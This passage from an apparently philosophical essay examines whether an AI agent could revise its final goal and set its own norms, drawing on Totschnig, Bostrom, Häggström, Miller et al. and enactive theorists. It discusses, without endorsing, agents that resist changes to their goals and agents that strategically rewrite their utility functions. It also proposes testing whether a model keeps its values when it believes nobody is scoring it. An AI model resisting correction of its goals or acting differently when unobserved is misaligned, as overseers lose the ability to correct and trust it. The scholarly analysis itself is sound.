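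None of these limits is defined by death or by the needs of a body, which matters for step 5. Frankfurt's comes closest to a fixed stake. He observes that people who care about something become vulnerable to losing it, and if they can't stop caring, they can't escape the loss by changing what they value. A parent's stake in a child fits the definition of a fixed stake, even though the life at risk isn't the parent's own.

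A defender of step 6 could reply that only living things can care in this way, or that creatures with no needs would have no reason to hold one another to anything. Neither claim follows from the arguments about self-legislation. Critics influenced by Wittgenstein have questioned whether biological needs can supply norms at all. The debate supports requiring a limit that the agent can't remove at will, but it doesn't settle whether that limit has to be biological.

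## Whether an agent can have a reason to change its final goal

Self-legislation requires both some revision and a limit on it, and the agent needs a reason for each revision. According to the finality argument, a rational agent cannot have a reason to revise its final goal, the goal it pursues as an end in itself.

### The finality argument

Totschnig reconstructs the argument from the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Omohundro. The argument starts from the premise that a rational agent must have a well-defined final goal, because a system without one would do nothing or act arbitrarily.

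The argument that an agent has no reason to change its final goal takes two forms. In the first, the agent judges every action by its current final goal, so it rejects replacing that goal because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. This form allows exceptions, since a change of goal might occasionally serve the old one. In the second, only a higher-ranking goal could justify the replacement, and by definition there is none. This rules out every exception, but it overlooks the possibility that the final goal could itself give the agent a reason to replace it.

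Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a weaker claim. He argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. But he lists four considerations that could outweigh this reason. Storing goals takes resources, as Omohundro also notes. Others may trust the agent more if they can see that its goals have changed, or they may simply have preferences about its goals. The agent may also want to become the kind of agent that is motivated by, say, compassion.

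The theorem on realistic agents comes closer to the stronger claim, but it assumes that nobody reacts to the agent's goals. Bostrom's weaker claim is still influential. The 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists preserving final goals among the commonly suggested examples of aims that would be useful to almost any agent.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject even the weaker claim. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has abandoned a goal isn't irrational to neglect it. This seems right about a goal that lapses. It is less convincing if a chess player who wants to win tomorrow's match takes a pill today that will remove the desire, because she makes winning less likely while she still wants to win.

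Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they show only that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational, not that it has a reason to do so.

### Old, new and third standards

The finality argument creates a dilemma when combined with step 2 of the argument, which claims that an agent free to revise its standard does best by adopting a trivial one. Suppose the chess player considers replacing its goal of winning with playing beautifully. If it judges the change by its present goal, it will agree only if playing beautifully helps it win, so it will never make the change for the sake of beauty. If it judges the change by the new goal, it will approve, but it could also approve "return 1" by judging that goal by its own standard.

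An agent might judge both goals by a third standard, such as which is worthier. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors suggested something like this when he asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a superintelligent AI that maximized paperclips couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that an AI that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure.

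This answer is consistent, but it makes the finality argument less informative. If every change of goal proves that the earlier goal wasn't final, no observation could count against the claim that final goals never change. Engineers who had watched a machine make paperclips for ten years couldn't use the claim to predict whether it would continue, because they wouldn't know whether making them was its final goal.

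According to Totschnig, defenders of the finality argument say that if someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family, she never had a truly final goal, because evolution and social influence left her with inconsistent motives. Häggström likewise suggests that people's flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion. But if people can set their own norms without a final goal, a machine might be able to as well.

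Totschnig considers the objection that a willingness to reconsider one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence. He finds it inconclusive because human intelligence is the only kind we know well, so it is hard to tell whether a trait belongs to intelligence in general or only to humans. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) relies on this objection when it cites him against the finality argument, although his own case rests on two other replies.

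### Whether reinterpreting a goal is self-legislation

Totschnig's first reply is that an agent understands its goal through its other concepts, so its understanding of the goal may change as it learns. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI might decide that an object shaped like a paperclip isn't a paperclip if the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who could have clipped it. It would then have no reason to turn the whole universe into such objects.

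Petersen suggests that designers might avoid this problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on other terms. The definition of a meter, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second, and all such definitions rest on scientific theories that could be wrong. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Someone given a goal that mentioned phlogiston today would have to decide whether to follow what the people who wrote it meant or what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

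The wording of a goal could therefore stay the same while the AI's conduct changed in ways its designers never expected. Totschnig calls this full autonomy "for all practical purposes", because the agent determines what its goal will actually be.

Whether reinterpreting a goal is self-legislation depends on how the agent chooses an interpretation. The designers' inability to predict the result doesn't show that it is, since they can't predict the weather far ahead either. If the agent is trying to find out what the goal requires, it is still following the goal it received, much as a judge can work out what a law covers without making a new law. If it can adopt any interpretation it likes, it can define "paperclip" so broadly that everything counts as one. This is the hidden power of revision that Hobbes warned about. Reinterpretation would be self-legislation only if something limited the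 agent's choice of interpretation without settling it completely.

Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a better understanding of reality could show an old goal to be meaningless or undefined, leaving nothing to interpret. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven, and it discovers that there is no heaven. Every possible future then scores zero, which is also the highest score. The goal has become a trivial standard because of what the AI learned, not because the AI chose to make it one.

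The finality argument gives this AI no reason to keep its goal, because keeping it is no better than dropping it. The AI could therefore adopt a new norm, but its old goal can't help it choose one, so if it cared about nothing else, it has no basis for choosing.

### Whether an agent must care about validity

Totschnig's second reply, which he calls "incontrovertible", is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognized.

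Totschnig expects an AI to change its original goal, and argues that this holds on all four of the main philosophical views about where values come from. The AI might find values in the objective world, in its own faculty of reason, in its evolution, or in its own will.

Understanding what makes a goal valid is different from caring whether your own goal is valid. An anthropologist can learn what makes a ritual valid for the people who practice it without feeling any obligation to perform it. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could understand everything people have said about valid goals and still keep that goal.

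Häggström makes a similar point in reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. They ask why it should be able to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström replies that the machine can consider both thoughts but will reject the second as false. For this machine, "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so killing everyone would have none if it left the number of wins unchanged.

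This reply assumes that the machine interprets value words in terms of its own goal. Häggström acknowledges that moral realism, the view that some moral facts don't depend on anyone's goals, leaves some questions unsettled. Bostrom argues that even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

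Designers might build an AI that cares whether its goals are valid, but defenders of the finality argument would then say that having valid goals was its final goal all along. Totschnig could reply that having a ground is part of what makes something a goal, so a machine that never looked for one wouldn't have goals. He might be right about the word "goal", but that wouldn't make the paperclip machine impossible, so it doesn't justify his conclusion that the fear of such a machine is "unfounded".

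In a research ethics blog post about Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that the whole discussion aims to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether that aim makes sense. The question is fair here, since an AI that demands a justification for its goals closely resembles a philosopher.

Totschnig also says that the process would show full autonomy whichever view of values is correct, but the views have different implications for self-legislation. An AI that found values in the world or in reason could be mistaken about them, and could make them its own by understanding the reasons for them. If its values came only from its will, it would need something to stop it from willing a trivial standard.

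### Whether autonomy requires changing one's goal

The computer scientist Louise Dennis rejects the finality argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), a commentary published alongside Totschnig's article. But she also denies that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous.

Dennis disputes the finality argument. She argues that no agent has a perfect model of the world, because such a model would have to be as complex as the world, so an agent may change its utility function by accident. Many AI designs also don't simply maximize expected utility. Some accept an action that is good enough and quick to find, some avoid risk, and others aim for enough paperclips instead of as many as possible. She thinks such systems might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

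These points count against the finality argument's claim that an agent never changes its final goal, but they don't explain what reason an agent could have to change it. An accident isn't a reason, and a rule that accepts any good-enough action permits a change of goal without giving a reason for it.

Dennis's argument about autonomy is stronger. She imagines an AI that chooses its lower goals to serve its highest one, which is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips until there are enough, then turns to something more useful. She expects Totschnig to deny that this AI is fully autonomous, because its highest goal never changes, but she thinks this is unclear and that many people would call it autonomous.

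She also points out that on some of Totschnig's own views about values, the AI couldn't change its values once it had found them. So he already accepts that an agent can be fully autonomous even with values it can't change. This agrees with Korsgaard's view that self-legislation depends on principles an agent can't cancel.

Dennis goes further and suggests that if people could impose values on an AI, it might be both fully autonomous and reliably friendly. This understates the difference between setting a norm and receiving one. But the fact that designers supplied a value doesn't by itself show that the AI lacks autonomy, since people get most of their values from others. The more important difference is that people can sometimes find fault with a value they grew up with. Dennis's AI can criticize its lower goals by asking whether they serve humanity, but it has no basis for criticizing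 that final goal.

### Changing a goal because it pays

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, examine cases in which an agent's present goal recommends a new one. They expect most such cases to meet three conditions:

1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
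3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

In one of their examples, an AI wants someone called Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gains 10 units of utility if she is nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gets 10 if it breaks its promise and only 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 0. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

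The AI's new norm isn't trivial, since the AI could violate it by breaking a promise. But the AI adopted it only because being trusted was useful, not because it judged that promises should be kept. It would have adopted a quite different norm if that had been more useful. In another example, a paperclip maximizer makes itself hate green paperclips so that its future enemies will produce green ones to hurt it, which increases the total number of paperclips.

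Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only to keep his customers, has the same kind of reason for his rule. Which norm benefits an agent also depends heavily on other agents. Miller and colleagues argue that if AIs had to compete intensely to survive, they might all converge on nearly the same utility function, whatever their original goals. Goals would then change on a large scale with very little self-legislation.

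An agent that adopts a goal for instrumental reasons can later become genuinely committed to it. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake. The AI that made itself trustworthy could likewise come to hold its norm sincerely. However, the finality argument would then apply to the new goal as it did to the old one.

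A series of such changes can also lead an agent to oppose what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and both adopt the goal of making paperclips and thumbtacks, weighted equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now works against paperclips, even though it chose each change to serve the goal it had at the time.

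The AI could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might add such a condition at every change, so that each new utility function had to be an improvement by the standards of all the earlier ones. This would protect the original goal, but only by letting it permanently limit which changes the AI could accept.

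### Drift and deliberate editing

Goals can also change without the agent judging the change by any standard. Herd and colleagues describe two ways learning could cause this. In motivation drift, an agent's preferences change, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. They explain that people can come to value things, such as money, that predict other rewards. In representation drift, the agent's concepts change. For example, someone who cares about pets might decide that cows are pets and begin to protect them.

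Goal drift, unlike wireheading, is not deliberate. It resembles a person gradually learning to like mushrooms. The finality argument might explain why an agent would refuse to edit its own goals, but it doesn't show that those goals will stay the same as the agent learns. Drift is therefore evidence against the prediction that a learning agent's goals never change. It isn't evidence of self-legislation, because the agent doesn't change its goal for a reason.

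Herd and colleagues also find that preventing one kind of change can make another more dangerous. Designers could hard-wire an agent's goals to stop its motives from drifting, but its concepts would still change as it learned, and its other motives couldn't correct a bad interpretation of the fixed goals. If designers instead let motives spread by association, as they do in people, the agent would be less vulnerable to a change in one concept but more likely to develop unwanted motives or to edit its motives for an easy reward.

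Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still believes in helping the poor, and suggest that helping has become rewarding in itself. The person's original reason may have been religious, but they can find a new one in moral philosophy or ordinary decency. If the suggested explanation is right, the new reason might only be a rationalization. But it could also be the start of a real revision, if the person asked how helping the poor fitted with everything else they cared about and was prepared to change their mind.

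### Revising values one at a time

The dilemma assumes that an agent has one goal and must judge a proposed change by that goal, by its replacement or by some higher standard. An agent with several values could instead examine each value in light of the others.

Suppose someone values loyalty, honesty and kindness, and a friend asks her to help hide the fact that he injured someone. Her concern for the injured person and her dislike of lying may lead her to conclude that loyalty to friends doesn't require covering up serious harm. Later, her revised idea of loyalty and her kindness may make her think she has been too blunt with people in the name of honesty. She has used loyalty and honesty to judge each other, so neither was her final standard, and she could revise kindness in the same way.

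Having several values doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to change its final goal. Imagine a machine that scores every outcome, with a weight of 0.5 on honesty, 0.3 on loyalty and 0.2 on kindness. If it lowered the weight on loyalty, it would later sacrifice some loyalty that is worth keeping under its present formula, so by that formula the change would make things worse. The machine therefore has a single final goal, the highest weighted score, and the finality argument applies to it.

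A machine could revise its values piecemeal only if it had no formula that settled every conflict in advance. Miller and colleagues cite a theorem from economics that a utility function can represent the preferences of any rational agent. But the theorem applies only to an agent that can already rank all its options consistently, and a piecemeal reviser is still working out some of its rankings. Those unsettled rankings might make it easier to exploit. Bostrom, writing about beliefs rather than values, says some inconsistency may do an agent little harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it.

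Like a realistic agent, the machine would also have to foresee how a revised value would affect its behavior. It would have to judge those effects by the values it wasn't revising. The revision would then have to change what the machine did, not only how it described its values.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things already have the first part of this arrangement. Their intelligence depends on many values that respond to different situations and are often inconsistent, which the paper considers useful for adapting to an unpredictable world. It also notes that the texts used to train language models express many different values, and that a model asked about a controversial issue will typically describe several aspects and strategies instead of one optimal solution. But a model can describe many values without holding any of them, or revising one because of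 another. In 2020, Dennis reported that there was no widely accepted method for adding new goals, even to AI systems that select among several.

Piecemeal revision avoids both sides of the original dilemma. The agent judges a change to one value by the values it keeps, so its reason for the change can go beyond serving the old value and doesn't depend on already accepting the new one. For example, an agent that kept kindness and loyalty would have a reason to reject "return 1" as a replacement for honesty, because if it were satisfied with everything, it would no longer protect anyone.

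A defender of the finality argument could say that the agent's real goal was to make its values coherent. But an agent that wanted only coherence could achieve it by dropping all its values except one, or by adopting a trivial standard that conflicts with nothing. The woman in the example wants to treat people well, and she cares about coherence because her values conflict about how to do so. The defender might then say that her whole method of revision is her final goal. In that sense people have final goals too, and having one doesn't prevent them from setting their own norms.

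I think piecemeal revision therefore escapes the dilemma, but it does not guarantee where the agent will end up. Keeping most values in place during each revision protects against sudden collapse, but it protects less well against slow erosion, in which the agent relaxes each value a little because the others have already become less demanding. A permanent veto for the original values would prevent this erosion only by making them final, as with the paperclip maximizer.

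Researchers could test whether a machine revises its values in this way by giving it a conflict that its training hadn't settled. They would need to see whether it changed one value for reasons based on its other values, and whether the change lasted in unrelated tasks when it believed nobody was scoring it. They could also offer it a change that made its standards easier to meet but that its other values didn't support, and see whether it refused.

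## Whether self-set norms require something the agent can lose

Revising values one at a time doesn't stop an agent from slowly relaxing them all. Living things seem to have some protection against this, because an animal that becomes content with less food than it needs will still starve. Enactive writers base a theory of norms on such facts. If the theory is right, self-legislation needs a fixed stake (step 5), which organisms have and present machines lack (step 6).

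### How a cell comes to have a norm

The theory starts with autopoiesis, a term the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined for the way a living system produces its own parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how this works in a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and the fats that form its membrane. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition, which the membrane and the proteins that carry substances across it maintain. Each process depends on the others, so the cell falls apart if they stop. A candle flame also lasts by using up energy, but it doesn't build the structures that keep it going.

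In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas traced need to metabolism. An organism lasts only by constantly replacing the matter it is made of, whereas a stone needs nothing to remain a stone. According to Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Jonas also held that artificial systems can exist without doing anything, while living systems maintain themselves against a constant threat of ceasing to exist.

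The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo turned this account of need into an account of norms. *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, by Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, quotes a 2005 passage in which he writes that self-production defines a norm, "to keep the unity going and distinct". But self-production alone gives a norm that a cell can only meet or fail. A cell that is still producing itself meets it, whether it is healthy or close to death.

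Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, adaptivity. By his definition, which *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) reproduces, an adaptive system that gets close to the limit of what it can survive distinguishes moving toward that limit from moving away, and acts to slow or reverse any movement toward it.

Suppose a bacterium has 60 units of stored energy, uses one unit a minute, and dies when it runs out. If it takes in half a unit a minute, it will die in two hours. If it swims somewhere richer and takes in one and a half units a minute, its reserve will grow by half a unit a minute. The bacterium is alive in both places, so by the pass-or-fail norm it is doing equally well. An adaptive bacterium responds to the difference while it still has time to act. This gives it a graded norm, by which one place is better than the other.

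Enactive writers often use the example of a bacterium swimming toward higher concentrations of sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency* that the bacterium's own chemistry makes sugar good for it and certain other compounds poisonous. If a fault made its internal signals always indicate rising sugar, the bacterium would keep swimming in whatever direction it faced and might starve. Its signals would be as favorable as possible, but no change in them could make starvation harmless.

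A bacterium might start to digest a different sugar and no longer need the first one, but that would change its chemistry, not just how it evaluates its surroundings. Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization, the relations it can't lose without disintegrating, from its structure, which can change a great deal. Stendera (2022), in *Beyond disintegration*, points out that an organism has to keep changing to survive but can't change too much. The enactive limit therefore lets an organism revise much about itself but not everything, and self-legislation seems to need this kind of limit.

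Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, gives death an even larger role, arguing that things can matter only to an individual that can die. Its life matters to it because it must constantly create the conditions of its own irreplaceable existence. On this view, mortality is part of what it is to have a perspective.

Froese acknowledges that this will not satisfy functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they consist of. A functionalist would expect a machine that responded to sugar, poison and danger exactly as an organism does to have the same kind of perspective. Froese's view rules this out unless the machine can also die. He tries to make the idea intuitive by describing two ancient worldviews that give death a similar role, but readers who don't already share the intuition have less reason to accept it.

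### How the theory applies to machines

Jaeger uses autopoiesis to argue that AI systems are not agents. He writes that the primary goal of any organism is to stay alive, and that "nobody told it to do so". An algorithm, he argues, always acts on behalf of the people who supply its instructions, objectives and data.

He accepts that a computer can simulate autopoiesis to some extent. Researchers have long known how to create self-producing patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of squares that change according to fixed rules. But these patterns are still software, and engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a living cell, the enzymes that read genes to make proteins are themselves proteins made from the cell's genes, whereas a computer's program doesn't produce the processor that runs it.

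The separation matters to step 6 because it lets a program outlast its machine. If a processor burns out, someone can run the same program on another, whereas a bacterium can't move its metabolism to a new body.

Jaeger's point about who supplies the goals is less convincing. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Scientists would have designed that system too, so design alone can't show that a system's goals aren't its own. By Jaeger's own account, what matters is whether the system produces and maintains itself once it exists.

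Barandiaran and Almendros apply a more detailed test to language models. Under their test, an agent must produce and sustain itself as an individual, its norms must arise from that activity, and it must be the source of its interactions with its environment. They conclude that language models fail the first requirement because people build and maintain them. The models also fail the second, because designers choose the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. They partly meet the third if additional software lets them plan and give themselves instructions, but otherwise they only respond to prompts.

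Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models have no norms of their own, partly because the models never detect their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. This is weak evidence, because they also note that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models. Their more important claim is that a language model has no precariousness, meaning that it doesn't need to do anything to go on existing, which would be true even if it corrected all its mistakes.

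Rafiee and Sutton help to explain why error detection isn't enough. They separate two questions about any system, whether it evaluates its own behavior and whether the criteria for that evaluation come from the system itself. They answer them as follows:

| System | How it evaluates its behavior | Where the criteria come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | It doesn't; correctness depends on labels from people | The labeled data |
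| Symbolic planning | It checks whether the specified conditions hold | Goals set in advance |
| Control system, such as a thermostat | It keeps measuring its distance from a target | A target set in advance |
| Reinforcement learning | It judges what its behavior leads to over time | An external reward function |
| Organism, on the enactive view | It responds to effects on its continued viability | Its need to maintain itself |

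Reinforcement learning therefore captures part of what enactive writers mean by a norm. A chess program can learn that an early sacrifice was a good move because it led to a win 30 moves later, but the program didn't decide that winning was good.

Rafiee and Sutton also consider agents with intrinsic motivation, which might reward themselves for getting better at predicting their surroundings. Such an agent can develop interests that nobody specified, but its designers still decided that better prediction should count as success.

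Rafiee and Sutton say language models can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals. This seems too pessimistic, and the model that checked its own Countdown solutions is a counterexample. But that model didn't decide what counted as a solution, so the example doesn't affect their claim about where the criteria come from.

### Success and correctness

Critics of the enactive theory question whether even the bacterium has a norm. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that Di Paolo and others confuse norms with dispositions, tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Their example is a heavy smoker called Manolo, who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. After his doctor warns him about lung disease, he still has the disposition but stops acting on it, because he now follows a norm that conflicts with it. A bacterium, by contrast, has only its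 dispositions, and nobody can correct it for acting on them.

They accept that a cell can succeed or fail at staying alive, but they distinguish conditions of success from conditions of correctness and argue that failing to survive doesn't make the cell's behavior incorrect. A cell might die because it behaved badly or because its surroundings were hostile, and they think nobody could tell these cases apart by a standard that belonged to the cell. They conclude that "the only wrong cell is the dead one".

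Adaptivity is an obvious reply, because it makes one place better than another long before the bacterium dies, but it answers only part of the objection. A graded measure of success is still a measure of success, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues could apply one to a river that reaches the sea by a shorter or longer route.

The example of the bacterium with faulty signals is a better reply. Part of their argument repeats the worry Wittgenstein raised with his diarist. They describe another of his examples, a pupil who learns to add 2 and then answers that 1000 + 2 is 1004. The pupil says he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000", which fits everything he was taught. If his interpretation were all that mattered, he couldn't be wrong. But a bacterium whose signals indicate sugar where there is none will starve, however consistently it responds to them. Its body provides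 a check that doesn't depend on a community or on how the bacterium classifies things.

It may also be possible to separate bad behavior from bad luck. The bacterium's behavior was at fault if it swam away from sugar within reach, and its surroundings were at fault if there was no sugar anywhere. However, a biologist makes this comparison, not the bacterium. Heras-Escribano and colleagues say that an agent can follow a norm only if it is aware that it could be in error, and they think it can acquire this awareness only if others have corrected it.

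Whether the bacterium has a norm therefore depends on what counts as a norm. If a norm is a standard that conduct can meet or fail, the enactive theory can explain how one applies to the bacterium, and even how it guides the bacterium's movements. But the theory doesn't show that the bacterium recognizes the norm, and an agent has to be able to recognize a norm to set one for itself.

### Whether survival is another external law

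A bacterium doesn't choose to need sugar. If a machine isn't autonomous because its designers gave it a goal, it's unclear why an organism should be autonomous when its goal of survival came from biology and might be just as externally imposed.

Enactive writers reply that nothing outside the organism imposes this law. Jaeger writes that the organism's goals originate in its own organization. They are right that the need for sugar comes from within the organism, but a law can come from within an agent that has not adopted it as its own. A craving also comes from a person's own body, and the woman with the electrode in her thalamus begged for protection from hers.

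Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, distinguish basic agency from full autonomy. They credit a bacterium with basic agency because it adjusts its behavior to serve its own survival. Full autonomy requires much more, including the ability to reflect critically on one's values and revise them, and values that don't result from manipulation or oppression. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. A bacterium can't critically revise its need for sugar either, so by these criteria it is no more autonomous than a language model, even though its survival depends on what it does.

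People can act against their need to survive. In a footnote, Jaeger mentions self-sacrifice and suicide as exceptions to the rule that organisms aim to stay alive. He explains most self-sacrifice by its benefits to relatives or other members of the species. These acts may be exceptions for his purposes, but they are important evidence about self-legislation. For example, a prisoner who refuses food to protest against an unjust law has set herself a norm that conflicts with the one her metabolism supplies, so her metabolism can't be the source of that norm.

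Her body still matters to the protest because she can't make starvation harmless by caring more about justice. Keeping her resolution therefore harms her, which gives other people good evidence that she is sincere. This suggests a more modest version of step 5, in which stakes show how strongly someone holds a norm but don't create it. Even this version has limits, since someone who loses nothing by keeping a promise has still kept it, although nobody can tell from this how much she would have given up to do so.

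### Norms that do not serve survival

Most human norms have little to do with staying alive. A musician who practices a difficult passage until it is right would usually survive if she played it badly. Enactive writers accept this and argue that the same kind of self-maintenance happens at other levels.

*The Problem of Meaning* gives smoking and morning coffee as examples of habits that may sustain themselves. Each time someone follows a habit, she strengthens the connections in her brain that make her likely to follow it again. She also arranges her surroundings to suit it, perhaps by leaving the coffee next to the kettle. The habit is precarious in its own way, because it disappears if she stops renewing it for long enough.

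Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a "mesh of habits" whose actions maintain an identity. Their example is one of themselves, a philosopher struggling to write the lines of their paper correctly. The norm for those lines comes from wanting to contribute to a debate, which is part of being a philosopher. Writing badly would make him a worse philosopher, though it wouldn't threaten his life.

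This extends the theory to norms that people care about, but makes it harder to tell a norm from a compulsion. The rats that pressed a lever for stimulation had a habit that sustained itself very effectively. If every such habit creates a norm, a rat that stopped pressing to eat would be violating one. An enactive writer could answer that the relevant identity is the whole network of habits, so a habit that destroys the others counts as a failure. That seems right, and it resembles how an agent with several values can use some of them to judge another. But the judgment then depends on how habits fit together rather than on the risk of death.

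Step 5 also has a problem. A smoker who quits and stops wanting cigarettes has lost a habit, but she needn't regard this as a loss. She has escaped the habit's norm partly by changing what she values, which a fixed stake is supposed to prevent. The enactive account therefore seems to use two kinds of stake. Metabolism provides one that the agent can't cancel, but it doesn't explain the musician's standard. That standard may be explained by her habits and identities, which she can gradually change.

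Stendera tests the connection with mortality more directly by asking how our world would change if technology greatly reduced our precariousness, or even removed it. Suppose a treatment made a woman unable to die. She could still break a promise to collect her daughter from school, and still be ashamed of breaking it. Perhaps only a creature that had once been mortal could have learned to make promises. But then a stake would be needed to acquire the ability to set norms, not to keep it.

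Barandiaran and Almendros say that training gives a language model's output the structure of purposeful behavior without giving the model any purposes. They would therefore disagree that the weaker claim helps the case for machines setting their own norms, even though language models learn from texts that mortal people wrote. A model can produce a convincing apology because it has learned how people apologize, but the apology doesn't show that the model holds itself to the norm mentioned in it.

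Habits may also be easier to build than metabolism. *The Problem of Meaning* reports that engineers have struggled to build robots that physically produce themselves. Some researchers have instead designed agents whose patterns of movement and perception sustain themselves, hoping these patterns will ground norms as habits do in people. If habits are enough to ground norms, step 6 is wrong that death is the source of every organism's norms, and a machine might not need a living body to set its own.

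### Autonomy without welfare

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen challenges step 5 in a different way in *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025). He describes an agent, Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She decides what to do by reflecting rationally. Her judgments about what is good or right are reasonably accurate and consistent, and she understands her circumstances. Nobody has manipulated her into having values she can't give up. Mogensen argues that these conditions are enough to make her autonomous, though he doesn't claim that every autonomous agent must meet them.

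He then argues that Artemis need not be a welfare subject, a being whose life can go better or worse for it. According to many theories of welfare, nothing can be good for someone who has no feelings. Pleasure and happiness are feelings, and a relationship or an achievement seems to benefit someone only if she can respond to it emotionally. Artemis is not described as having feelings. She could therefore govern herself even if nothing were good or bad for her.

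Some philosophers reject the claim about feelings. They might say, for example, that knowledge is good for anyone who has it, whether or not she enjoys it. Mogensen gives reasons to doubt that Artemis would necessarily have access to such goods, but he doesn't claim to rule them all out.

Mogensen also needs to explain how an agent without feelings could have a reason to act. He discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he doesn't enjoy it or think it will do any good. The man's tendency explains his behavior without making it sensible. Mogensen thinks that either a feeling or a belief that something is worth doing could make it sensible, so Artemis could act for reasons based on her beliefs alone.

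Whether Artemis refutes step 5 depends on what counts as a stake. If only a loss of welfare counts, and Mogensen is right, Artemis is an autonomous agent without a stake. But she could still lose things in a broader sense. Suppose she has decided to protect a forest because she judges it worth protecting. If someone destroys the forest, or destroys her, her project fails even if she can't be sad about it. Mogensen argues that killing such an agent for a trivial reason would wrong her, even though it wouldn't harm her.

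A defender of step 5 could say that this broader kind of loss is enough. But it is a fixed stake only if Artemis can't escape it by deciding that the forest doesn't matter. She can't because she judges values competently and would see that the decision was unjustified. Her standard therefore stays demanding because she responds to reasons, whether or not she has a body that could break down.

Mogensen stipulates that Artemis has these abilities because he wants to know what would follow if such an agent existed. He doesn't explain how to build one. His argument also leaves open whether she sets her norms or discovers them, since her judgments have to be accurate. Still, a coherent description of an agent who governs herself without a fixed stake gives some reason to doubt step 5, the claim that self-legislation needs one.

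### What a machine could lose

If step 5 is right after all, a machine could set its own norms only if it had a fixed stake, so it matters whether engineers could give it one. Any proposed stake must pass two tests. Rewriting the machine's evaluation must not remove the loss, and the loss must be the machine's own, not only its owner's.

Battery charge is the simplest candidate for something the agent can lose. Suppose a robot scores its own state as good whenever its charge is above 20%. If it can edit this rule, it can make every charge level count as good. But it will still stop moving when the battery is empty, so the physical loss doesn't depend on the rule.

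It's less clear that this is a loss for the robot. Someone can recharge the battery, and the robot will carry on where it stopped. Guckelsberger and Salge point out that turning off an ordinary robot usually does it little harm, because it doesn't need to maintain and repair itself constantly as a living body does. The same doubt applies to the budgets of the agents in *OpenLife*. Guckelsberger and Salge add that a limit set by designers doesn't meet the enactive requirement that a system generate its own identity.

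They also observe that someone can switch off a robot with a full battery, so charge is a poor measure of whether the robot can keep itself going. They suggest measuring the robot's empowerment, which is how much its actions could affect what it senses next:

E = max I(S; A)

Here A is the robot's action and S is its next sensor reading. I(S; A) is how much information the reading carries about the action, and the maximum is over all the ways the robot could choose its actions. If it has four possible actions and each reliably leads to a different reading, E is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of them lead to the same reading, E falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. When the robot is off, it can't affect anything and E is zero.

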